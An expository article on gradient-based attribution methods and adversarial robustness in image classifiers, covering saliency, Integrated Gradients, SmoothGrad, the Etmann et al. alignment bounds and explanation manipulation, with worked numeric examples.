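# Gradient-based attribution and model robustness: what the mathematical bounds show and where they stop

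## Attribution vectors, gradients and the kinds of robustness

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output by scoring each part of its input. For a photograph that a network labels "gazelle", such a method gives every pixel a number meant to show how much it mattered to the label. The list of numbers is called an attribution vector, or an attribution map when it is laid out in the shape of the photograph and coloured. The scores are computed from the gradient, the set of derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature.

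Gradient-based attribution methods have become linked to a weakness of neural networks. Many accurate image classifiers change their answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice, and researchers have developed training procedures that make models harder to fool in this way. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) reported that the gradients of models trained like this look far more like the pictured object than the gradients of ordinary models do. Others have since proved inequalities that link resistance to small changes with likeness between gradient and input. Whether this likeness makes the explanations any truer is still disputed.

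### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as dividing the space of all inputs into regions with different labels, which meet at the decision boundary. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

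Take a classifier that sorts pairs of numbers x = (x₁, x₂) into "day" and "night". Its day logit is S(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂, and its night logit is always 0. For the input (3, 4) the day logit is 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, and softmax gives day a probability of e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + 1), or about 0.92.

The input gradient of the day logit is g = (0.4, 0.3) at every input because the function is linear. The inner product ⟨x, g⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, which here equals the logit, 2.4. The Euclidean norm ‖x‖ is the length of a vector, which is 5 for the input and 0.5 for the gradient. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

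The label changes at the line where S = 0, and the shortest path there runs directly opposite the gradient. Each unit moved in that direction lowers S by 0.5, so the distance to the line is 2.4 / 0.5 = 4.8. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial robustness, ρ(x), as this distance, which is the size of the smallest change that gives the input a different label. A second classifier with weights (2, −0.9) has the same logit at the same input but is much less robust there.

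| At the input (3, 4) | Weights (0.4, 0.3) | Weights (2, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Day logit | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Day probability | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.5 | 2.19 |
| Cosine similarity of input and gradient | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Distance to the boundary | 4.8 | 1.09 |

Both classifiers are equally confident, but the one with the steeper gradient changes its prediction when the input moves less than a quarter as far. In a linear classifier with no constant term, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is exactly ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient, so robustness increases with alignment. The alignment theorems concern how much of this relationship holds in deep networks, which are not linear.

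### From gradient to scores

The oldest of the methods uses the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear case, where the size of a weight shows the importance of a pixel. They then replaced the network near a given image by its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that best matches it there, and read off the weights:

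φᵢ(x) = |∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest value across the three channels. The result marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They used the logit because a softmax probability can rise merely from a fall in the other classes' scores. But Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues pointed out in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) that a feature adding the same amount to every logit may have a large logit gradient, even though it has no effect on the softmax output.

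Shrikumar and colleagues also described gradient times input, φᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ, which is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if xᵢ were set to zero. In the small classifier it gives (1.2, 1.2), attributing the logit equally to the two features although their weights differ. A drawback of multiplying by the input is that any feature with a value of zero also scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a black ball on a white background, where every pixel of the ball scores zero if black is coded as 0.

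Both methods look at the slope in one place, and that fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output of 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, a neutral input such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

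IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

With baseline 0 in the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. The scores always sum to S(x) − S(x′). This property is called completeness and follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) yields scores of ½ and ½, while the baseline (1, 0) yields 0 and 1. Both results are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline. Gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 1, which sum to 2 although the output is 1.

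SmoothGrad addresses a different complaint, that raw gradient maps look like static. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives for a single pixel while adding a faint trace of noise to an image. The image looked the same to a person and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivatives swung sharply. Their method therefore averages the map M over n noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

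Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that averaging more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed the maps little. They judged the maps by eye because no correct map existed for comparison. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, while averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. Even the signed average therefore describes a slightly different model from the one in use. Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the static in raw maps reflects how the network decides or is a fault of the method, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls this uncertain.

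### Four properties that are easy to run together

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness is how well a prediction withstands the worst-case small change to the input. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe that most networks withstand large amounts of random noise but fail under a tiny change designed to fool them. Attribution stability concerns the explanation, and is high when the attribution vector changes little as the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity, one measure of instability, is the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a chosen distance of x. The linear classifier with weights (2, −0.9) has a fragile prediction but a perfectly stable plain gradient, because its gradient is the same at every input.

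Nielsen and colleagues want an attribution map to stay the same under small changes that don't affect the decision, but to change when an attack alters the decision, so more stability is not always better.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A program trained on human-written explanations can produce plausible text about a model's decisions with no guarantee that any of it is faithful. Researchers have no ground truth for checking faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish the model's errors from the attribution method's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*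 (2026) reports that researchers still rely on proxies with different assumptions, that their conclusions vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem.

Perceptual alignment is how closely a gradient or map resembles what people see as relevant in the input. It often makes a map plausible, though an explanation can also be convincing without resembling anything. Theorems need a numerical measure in place of human judgment. Etmann and colleagues use input alignment, α(x), which is the absolute inner product of the input with the predicted class's logit gradient, divided by the gradient's length. They warn against equating it with interpretability. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels are 0 and add nothing to the inner product, even where the gradient correctly marks the absence of a stroke as evidence.

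A bank that sends every loan applicant a letter explaining its decision can fail on any one of these counts while meeting the other three. Suppose it approves an applicant whose income is just above the minimum. The letter gives income as the reason, which is true, sensible and the same for anyone with similar earnings, but the decision lacks robustness because a slightly lower income would have led to a refusal. Another applicant is refused for falling far short on both income and savings, by nearly equal margins, and the letter gives only the larger shortfall as the reason. A trivial change in savings would change the reason but not the refusal, so only stability is missing.

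Only faithfulness fails if the bank refuses everyone from a certain district and tells them all that their income is too low. A low-paid applicant from that district gets a firm decision and a steady, plausible reason, but the reason is false. Only plausibility fails if the bank refuses every application sent in the middle of the night and says so. Someone who applied at 2 a.m. gets a firm refusal and a true, steady reason, but no reader would pick out the time of day as relevant.

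### Adversarial training and the gradients it produces

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a prediction robust. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its loss L, a measure of how wrong its output is for the true label y. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each input:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

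For each training image, the program randomly perturbs a copy, changes it in steps that raise the loss, moves it back within ε of the original whenever it exceeds that distance, and then updates the weights on the result. The limit ε may apply to the Euclidean length of the change or to the largest change in any one pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Tsipras and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 4/255 on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and 0.005 on a restricted set of ImageNet photographs. The procedure takes more computation and, on the full datasets, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

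Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display. When they used larger perturbations to raise the loss, the perturbed images looked like members of another class for robust networks and like noisy copies of the originals for standard ones. The researchers suggested that people ignore small pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them too comes to rely on features that people use.

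This evidence was limited, given how much later work relied on it. Tsipras and colleagues made the comparison by eye, on selected images, and called their experiments "only exploratory". They also plotted gradients of the loss, whereas most attribution methods use a logit. This matters little with two classes and the usual loss (−log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true label), because the loss gradient is then −(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the true class's logit and the other's. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients of all the logits. The effect was also not unique to adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues credit Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) with finding more human-like gradients after penalising the gradient during training.

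A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), worked out a case that shows the mechanism. For a linear classifier that separates two clouds of points, robust training turns the gradient towards the line joining the centres of the clouds. The gradient then shows how typical members of the two classes differ, which a person could well recognise.

### What a bound can establish

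An upper bound is a value that a quantity has been proven not to exceed, and a lower bound is a value that it has been proven not to fall below. Tsipras and colleagues prove an upper bound on accuracy under attack for an artificial task in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each only weakly related to it. If an attacker can shift every feature by a small amount, any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack.

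At 1% error, accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19%, which is a strong result. At 4% error the ceiling is 76%, but actual accuracy under attack may be far lower, so the higher ceiling does not show that a less accurate classifier is more robust. At 6% error the ceiling is 114%. The bound still holds when the error is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, but it is vacuous because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

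A bound that relates two quantities can become vacuous if its error term is large. Suppose a theorem states that robustness is at most input alignment plus an error term. If robustness is 4.8, an error term of 0.1 means that alignment must be at least 4.7, but an error term of 6 allows any alignment from zero upwards. A small error term means that high robustness requires high alignment, but a model with high alignment may still have low robustness. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit in their inequalities may be far above the actual robustness. The same theorem can therefore be informative for one model and image but vacuous for another.

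None of these quantities measures faithfulness, which is how correctly an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on. A proof that robust models must have gradients resembling their inputs would explain what Tsipras and colleagues saw, but it would not settle whether those gradients are more faithful. The question is whether there is a mathematical reason that robustness, faithfulness and likeness to human perception occur together, or whether they are separate properties that some training methods happen to improve at once.

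## The view that robust models have gradients that follow the input

Tsipras and colleagues had seen pictures emerge in the gradients of adversarially trained networks but had not proved why. Etmann and colleagues proposed a mostly geometric explanation. In a linear classifier, as the day-and-night example showed, robustness increases with the alignment of gradient and input. If a deep network behaves enough like a linear classifier, making it more robust should turn its gradient towards the input, and a person would recognise the picture in the gradient. In a conference talk, Etmann and colleagues called this explanation "remarkably simple" and then added "but not quite".

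### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes that outputs the sign of a score S(x) = ⟨x, w⟩, where w holds the weights. Suppose the score at x is positive. A change e to the input adds ⟨e, w⟩ to the score, so the label flips only when ⟨e, w⟩ drops below −⟨x, w⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger in absolute size than the product of their lengths. A change of length r can therefore lower the score by at most r‖w‖, and it does so when it points directly against w. The distance to the boundary follows:

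ρ(x) = |⟨x, w⟩| / ‖w‖ = α(x)

The last step holds because w is the gradient, which makes the middle expression the definition of input alignment.

With weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), the score is 10 and the gradient has length 5, so robustness and alignment are both 10/5 = 2. Moving two units against the gradient leads to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is 0. Both quantities are at most the length of the input, √5 (about 2.24), and they reach it only if the weights point in the same direction as the input or the opposite direction.

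The equality breaks once the score includes a constant b, called a bias. Robustness becomes |⟨x, w⟩ + b| / ‖w‖, but the gradient and the alignment stay as they were. The triangle inequality then gives only an upper bound:

ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖

A bias of −5 lowers the score at (2, 1) to 5 and the robustness to 1, while the alignment stays at 2 and the bound is 3. A bias of +5 raises the score to 15 and the robustness to 3, which equals the bound. Etmann and colleagues restore the equality between alignment and robustness by measuring alignment at a shifted input, ξ = x + (b/‖w‖)(w/‖w‖). For the bias of −5, ξ is (1.4, 0.2), where the alignment is 1, the same as the robustness at (2, 1).

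### More than two classes

A classifier with many classes changes its label when some rival's logit catches up with that of the predicted class. What matters is the difference between two logits, since adding the same function to all of them alters every gradient and no decision. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is rarely feasible in a deep network. Etmann and colleagues therefore treat the logits as linear around x, apply the formula for the linear case to each rival j of the predicted class i, and take the smallest result. This is linearized robustness:

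ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of [ Sᵢ(x) − Sⱼ(x) ] / ‖∇Sᵢ(x) − ∇Sⱼ(x)‖

A network with ReLU activations divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. If the region around x reaches at least as far as the nearest point on the decision boundary, linearized robustness equals the true distance to that point. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that this condition usually fails in practice. But on 1,000 validation images each from MNIST and ImageNet, they found that linearized robustness still correlated tightly with the distances found by a Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

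Let g be the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and g† the gradient of the difference between that logit and the nearest rival's. Binarized alignment is input alignment with g† in place of g:

α†(x) = |⟨x, g†⟩| / ‖g†‖

In a linear classifier with any number of classes and no biases, robustness equals the binarized alignment α†, but it need not equal the input alignment α. Suppose class A has the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂, class B has 3x₁, and class C always has 0. At (2, 1) the logits are 10, 6 and 0. The boundary with C is 10/5 = 2 away. The logits of A and B differ by 4x₂, so the boundary with B is only 4/4 = 1 away. Robustness and α† are therefore both 1, while α, computed from A's gradient of (3, 4), is 2. A's gradient includes the weight on x₁, but B has the same weight, so x₁ does not help separate the two classes.

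### Why networks without biases resemble linear ones

Linearized robustness equals binarized alignment for any network, linear or not, whose logits are positive one-homogeneous, meaning that f(ax) = a·f(x) for every positive number a. ReLU, matrix multiplication, convolution and pooling all have this property, so a network that combines them without biases has it too.

Differentiating both sides of f(ax) = a·f(x) with respect to a, and then setting a to 1, gives Euler's identity:

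⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ = f(x)

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves the same identity for ReLU networks without biases. Applying the identity to the difference between two logits turns the numerator of linearized robustness into ⟨x, g†⟩, so ρ̃(x) = α†(x). This equality holds wherever the network's gradient exists, even if the network has a vast number of linear regions. However, it applies to the linearized distance to the boundary, and the true distance may differ if the gradient changes between x and the boundary.

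Most networks do have biases. Etmann and colleagues deal with them by scaling the biases along with the input. If the input and all the biases double together, the output of every layer doubles as well, so Euler's identity applies to both jointly. Each logit then splits into two parts:

Sᵢ(x) = ⟨x, ∇ₓSᵢ(x)⟩ + ⟨b, ∇_b Sᵢ(x)⟩

The first part, the input term, equals the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The second part, the bias term βᵢ(x), is the difference between the logit and that sum. The decomposition covers networks with skip connections and batch normalization, provided the running means in batch normalization count as biases.

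The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has two biases, both equal to 1. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 1 and the two biases cancel, so the input term of 0.5 accounts for the whole output. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias term. The bias term changes only when the input crosses from one linear region into another.

### The bounds and their error terms

Let β† be the predicted class's bias term minus the nearest rival's. Putting the decomposition into the definition of linearized robustness gives an exact equation:

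ρ̃(x) = | ⟨x, g†⟩/‖g†‖ + β†/‖g†‖ |

The triangle inequality then yields the tighter of the two bounds in Etmann and colleagues' main theorem:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α†(x) + |β†| / ‖g†‖

The last term, the offset term, is the distance from the origin (the input whose features are all zero) to the linearized network's flat decision boundary. It is zero if the boundary passes through the origin, as in the linear case without a bias.

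People who plot gradients usually plot g, not g†, so the theorem has a further step. Replacing the direction of g† with that of g introduces an error, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖ g†/‖g†‖ − g/‖g‖ ‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

The new middle term, the direction term, depends on the angle between the gradient of the predicted class and the gradient that separates this class from its rival. At 60 degrees, two vectors of length 1 are a distance of 1 apart, and the direction term equals the length of the input. Linearized robustness can never exceed the length of the input plus the offset term, so at 60 degrees or more the inequality places no restriction on α. This is most likely when the rival class responds to features similar to those of the predicted class, because subtracting their gradients removes most of what the two have in common.

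| Classifier at (2, 1) | ρ̃ | α† | α | Offset term | Direction term | Bound using α† | Bound using α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (3, 4), bias 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Weights (3, 4), bias −5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights (3, 4), bias +5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Three classes A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 3.41 |

Etmann and colleagues state their theorem as an upper bound only, but the exact equation supports more than that. For any two numbers u and v, the reverse triangle inequality says that |u + v| and |u| differ by at most |v|. Applied to the equation for ρ̃, it gives a two-sided form:

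| ρ̃(x) − α†(x) | ≤ |β†| / ‖g†‖

When the offset term is small, high binarized alignment guarantees high linearized robustness, and vice versa. The classifiers with biases of −5 and +5 lie at the two ends of the permitted range, at 1 and 3. By the same argument, ρ̃ and α differ by at most the sum of the direction and offset terms.

The guarantee disappears when the offset term exceeds the alignment. With weights (3, 4), a bias of 15 and the input (−2, −1), the score is −10 + 15 = 5 and the robustness is 1. The alignment is 2 and the offset term is 3, so the two-sided form only places robustness between −1 and 5. The gradient points largely away from the input, but the alignment is the same as before because the definition takes an absolute value. A gradient map that looked like the photographic negative of an image would have the same alignment as one that looked like the image.

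A second theorem carries over the trick of shifting the input. It uses ξ = x + (β†/‖g†‖)(g†/‖g†‖) and the gradient γ of the predicted class's logit at ξ:

ρ̃(x) ≤ |⟨ξ, γ⟩|/‖γ‖ + ‖ξ‖ · ‖ g†/‖g†‖ − γ/‖γ‖ ‖

The bound no longer has an offset term, but it concerns the alignment at a different image, ξ. It is informative about x only if ξ is close to x and the gradient at ξ points in nearly the same direction as g†.

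### How training could turn the gradient towards the input

These inequalities relate robustness and alignment in a trained model but don't explain why training should produce either. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism. In a network without biases, the gradient at x has a part that points along x and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds nothing to the logit at x, so fitting the training data gives no reason to remove it. But it makes the gradient longer, which brings the boundary closer to x. A penalty on the gradient's length removes the part at right angles without changing the logit.

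For the input (2, 1), the weights (3, 4) split into (4, 2), which points along the input, and (−1, 2), which is at right angles to it. Dropping the second part leaves the score at 10 but shortens the gradient from 5 to about 4.47. Robustness therefore rises from 2 to 2.24, the most that any linear classifier without a bias can achieve at this input.

Walker and colleagues prove a general version for data they call sparse, meaning a model can change its loss on any one training example independently of the others. If the combined size of the gradients and offsets is limited, the classifier with the lowest loss has gradients that are all multiples of the input. They also prove that when the ratio of offset to gradient is at most λ, linearized robustness is at most ‖x‖ + λ, and that these fully aligned classifiers reach this bound.

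The assumption of sparse data matters because a real network uses the same weights for every image, so it cannot always adjust its gradient at each image separately. When Walker and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 MNIST digits and added more strongly rotated, shifted and noisy copies, alignment fell. On CIFAR-10, alignment rose with model size. Alignment therefore depends partly on how freely a model can adjust its gradient at each training example.

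### What the experiments found

Etmann and colleagues needed models that differed in robustness but had the same architecture and training data. They used double backpropagation, which adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the usual loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(x, y; θ) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y; θ)‖² ]

A larger λ gives a more robust model. The researchers trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with λ between 10 and 180,000. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, with λ from 10⁴ to 10⁷. For each model, they created 1,000 adversarial examples with each of three attacks, calculated linearized robustness, and compared the medians.

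On ImageNet, median alignment rose more than proportionally with median robustness, under every measure of robustness used. On MNIST it also rose, but levelled off among the most robust models. These results are good evidence that alignment rises with robustness on average, at least for models made robust by a gradient penalty.

The result was weaker for individual images. Within a single MNIST model, images with higher linearized robustness (their estimated distance from the decision boundary) had clearly higher alignment with their gradients. None of the ImageNet models showed a visible correlation between linearized robustness and alignment.

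Etmann and colleagues give a statistical reason why the ImageNet medians could still rise. In their ImageNet model, the inner product of the image with the normalized gradient had a median of about zero before they took absolute values. Median alignment then measures how widely these signed values spread around zero, and this spread grew with robustness. "Gradients that follow the input" overstates this result, since the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it.

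The researchers also checked how much of each bound came from alignment and how much from the error terms:

| Quantity | ImageNet, as robustness rises | MNIST, as robustness rises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of α† in the bound that uses it | Rises from under 0.55 to almost 0.85 | Starts as nearly the whole bound, then falls strongly |
| Share of α in the bound that uses it | Rises about sevenfold | Changes comparatively little |
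| Median input term relative to median logit difference | Rises from about 40% to almost 100% | Stays near 100%, then drops below 50% |

### The explanation by local linearity

Etmann and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the link between robustness and alignment is limited by how closely the network locally resembles a linear classifier. ImageNet is a hard problem, so an accurate network has to be very non-linear, and its error terms start out large. They conjecture that the gradient penalty makes such a network more linear. Alignment would then rise both because robustness increases and because the link between the two becomes stronger, which would explain the steep rise in the medians.

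On MNIST the penalty seems to have had the opposite effect. The networks were close to homogeneous at first, and the input term supplied almost all of the difference between the top two logits. When median linearized robustness reached about 2.4, the input term's share dropped suddenly, and alignment levelled off at around the same point. A model heavily penalized for steep gradients can still keep its logits far apart through its bias terms, and Etmann and colleagues suggest that this is what happened.

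This explanation fits the data well, but it rests mainly on medians. Two quantities can have equal medians across a thousand images without being close on any particular image, so a median input term near 100% of the median logit difference doesn't show that the offset was small for each image. The lack of correlation on ImageNet is a reason to suspect that the offset wasn't small for many of them.

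"Local linearity" also covers two separate conditions. If the network is linear between the input and the boundary, linearized robustness is close to true robustness. If the offset is small, linearized robustness is close to binarized alignment. A classifier can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, a classifier with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5 has a straight boundary, but its robustness is half its alignment.

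Recent measurements support the idea that robust networks are less curved. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure the curvature of decision boundaries without projecting them onto a plane, and applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the test images and made them flatter, especially close to the images. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy. Etmann and colleagues had conjectured that robust networks flatten in this way, and these results extend the idea to a different method of making networks robust. But a flat boundary can lie at any distance from the origin, so the results do not show that the offset term shrinks too.

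### When the attacker's limit is set per pixel

All the theorems above measure changes to the input by their Euclidean length. Etmann and colleagues left open whether a different measure would change the results, and in the linear case it does. Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε. The worst such change lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Three weight vectors that all give a score of 10 at the input (2, 1) then rank differently:

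| Weights | Euclidean distance to the boundary | Smallest per-feature change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 | 1.43 |
| (4, 2), along the input | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (5, 0), larger feature only | 2 | 2 |

The best weights are proportional to the input when the limit on changes is Euclidean, but they ignore the smaller feature when each feature's change is limited separately. Many of the adversarially trained networks whose gradients first attracted attention were trained against per-pixel changes, so the argument from alignment does not apply to them directly.

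*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops this alternative for networks with two layers. Adversarial training there acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute values, which pushes many values to zero and produces a sparse gradient map, with most of its weight on few pixels. Measurements on real networks confirmed the effect. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also reports that adversarial training typically makes maps sparser. A sparse map looks cleaner than a noisy one even if its direction is no closer to that of the image, so sparsity may explain some of the improvement people saw in robust models' gradients.

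### Alignment as a training target, and as a stand-in for interpretability

If robust models have aligned gradients, it is tempting to train for alignment in the hope of gaining robustness. Etmann and colleagues suggest a penalty for this purpose:

λ ( ‖x‖² ‖∇Sᵢ(x)‖² − ⟨x, ∇Sᵢ(x)⟩² )

The expression is zero only if the gradient is zero or parallel to the input. For the input (2, 1), it equals 25λ with weights (3, 4) and 0 with weights (4, 2). They warn that the first part of the expression also penalises the gradient's length, which is known to increase robustness by itself, so an experiment would have to separate the two effects.

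Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, applied the idea differently, citing the bound as motivation. They trained a network to match the gradient maps of a trained "teacher" network, then gradually narrowed the set of pixels that could change its decision. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model kept 54.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, compared with 44.0% for standard adversarial training. The bound alone does not predict this gain, because the numerator of the offset term, which Sarkar and colleagues write as a constant, depends on the network's weights and can change during training. The classifiers with biases of 0 and −5 have the same alignment, but one is twice as robust as the other.

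Etmann and colleagues caution against equating alignment with interpretability, both because of the blank backgrounds of MNIST and because alignment depends on how the image is encoded, including its colour space and pixel normalization. They expect higher alignment to go with better explanations for most kinds of images, as long as the increase occurs in the regions that distinguish the classes. The definition does not include this restriction, because the inner product covers the whole image and gives the most weight to pixels with large values, whether they belong to the object or to the sky behind it. Alignment is highest when the gradient is an exact multiple of the input. The attribution map would then be a recognisable copy of the image, but it would not show which part of the image led to the label.

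## The view that a reliable explanation is one that resists small changes

Input alignment compares a gradient with the image it explains. Another test of an explanation compares the attribution maps of two nearly identical images. If the images look the same to a person and the network gives them the same output, they should also get the same explanation.

Suppose a network finds pneumonia in a chest X-ray and its attribution map marks a patch in the left lung. A second copy of the X-ray, with noise too faint to see, gets the same diagnosis with the same confidence, but the map now marks the collarbone. A doctor has no reason to trust either map, since nothing about the patient or the diagnosis has changed. But stability alone does not make a map reliable, since a method that marks the centre of every image is perfectly stable and its maps contain no information about the network.

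### Changing the map while the output stays the same

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how badly common methods can fail this test. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and used the attribution map of a cat photograph as a target. They then adjusted the dog's pixels in small steps to reduce this sum:

‖φ(x′) − φ_target‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

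Here x′ is the altered image, φ is the attribution map and f is the network's full output vector. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values.

The researchers repeated this on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The altered images looked like the originals and kept their labels, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001, but their attribution maps closely resembled the targets. In one demonstration, the map showed a sentence disclosing the manipulation. The attack also worked on three other network architectures.

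An attacker with full access to the network found these worst cases by searching over hundreds or thousands of steps. These cases show that a network's output barely restricts its attribution map, but they do not show that maps change this much under ordinary noise.

### How far the gradient can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result through the shape of the network's function. Let g be the score of the predicted class. All inputs with the same score c form a surface S, much as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. An altered image with an unchanged score lies on the same surface as the original.

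The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. Dividing it by its length gives the unit normal:

n(x) = ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The unit normal can replace the attribution map, because dividing every pixel's score by the same number does not change the pixels' relative importance. How much the map can change then depends on how much the normal can turn as a point moves along S. In the day-and-night classifier, S is a straight line, so the normal never turns.

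On a curved surface, how fast the normal turns depends on the direction of travel. The principal curvatures are the rates along a special set of perpendicular directions, and the largest in absolute value, λ_max, is the fastest rate at that point. A circle of radius r has one principal curvature, of size 1/r. Moving one unit along a circle of radius 5 turns the normal by 0.2 radians, and the distance between the starting and ending unit normals is about 0.2. On a circle of radius 0.5, the same movement turns the normal by 2 radians, and the distance is 1.68.

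The total change cannot exceed the fastest rate multiplied by the distance travelled. The relevant distance is the geodesic distance d_S, the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface. This gives the theorem:

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d_S(p, q) ≤ βC · d_S(p, q)

The second inequality comes from the network's structure. Differentiating the unit normal shows that no principal curvature exceeds the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, divided by the length of the gradient. For a network with smooth activations, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the size of the Hessian is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, where β measures how sharply the activations bend. They also assume that the gradient's length stays above some positive number near p, and the constant C combines the two limits. Without this assumption the bound fails, because the gradient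 vanishes at a peak of the function and the normals around it point in every direction. The nearby part of the surface must also be in one piece, so that a path connects the two points.

Under the theorem, instability can arise because the surface bends sharply or because it is so folded that two images with almost the same pixels are far apart along it. This is more useful for explaining why maps are fragile than for limiting how fragile they can be, since the bound is probably too loose to be useful for a deep network. Two unit vectors never differ by more than 2, so the bound is vacuous once its right-hand side reaches 2, and C contains products of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, products that can be enormous.

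### Kinks in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the surface S consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. For example, if g(x) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁), the normal is (0, 1) where x₁ is negative and (0.71, 0.71) where x₁ is positive. Crossing from one side to the other changes the normal by 0.77, however short the step, so no finite λ_max can bound the change for all step sizes.

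Softplus is a smooth substitute for ReLU:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU when β is large, and lowering β rounds off the kink. In the example, the curvature at x₁ = 0 is about 0.18β, so lowering β from 100 to 1 reduces the curvature from about 18 to 0.18. When β is 1, a step of 0.01 along the surface changes the normal by no more than about 0.002.

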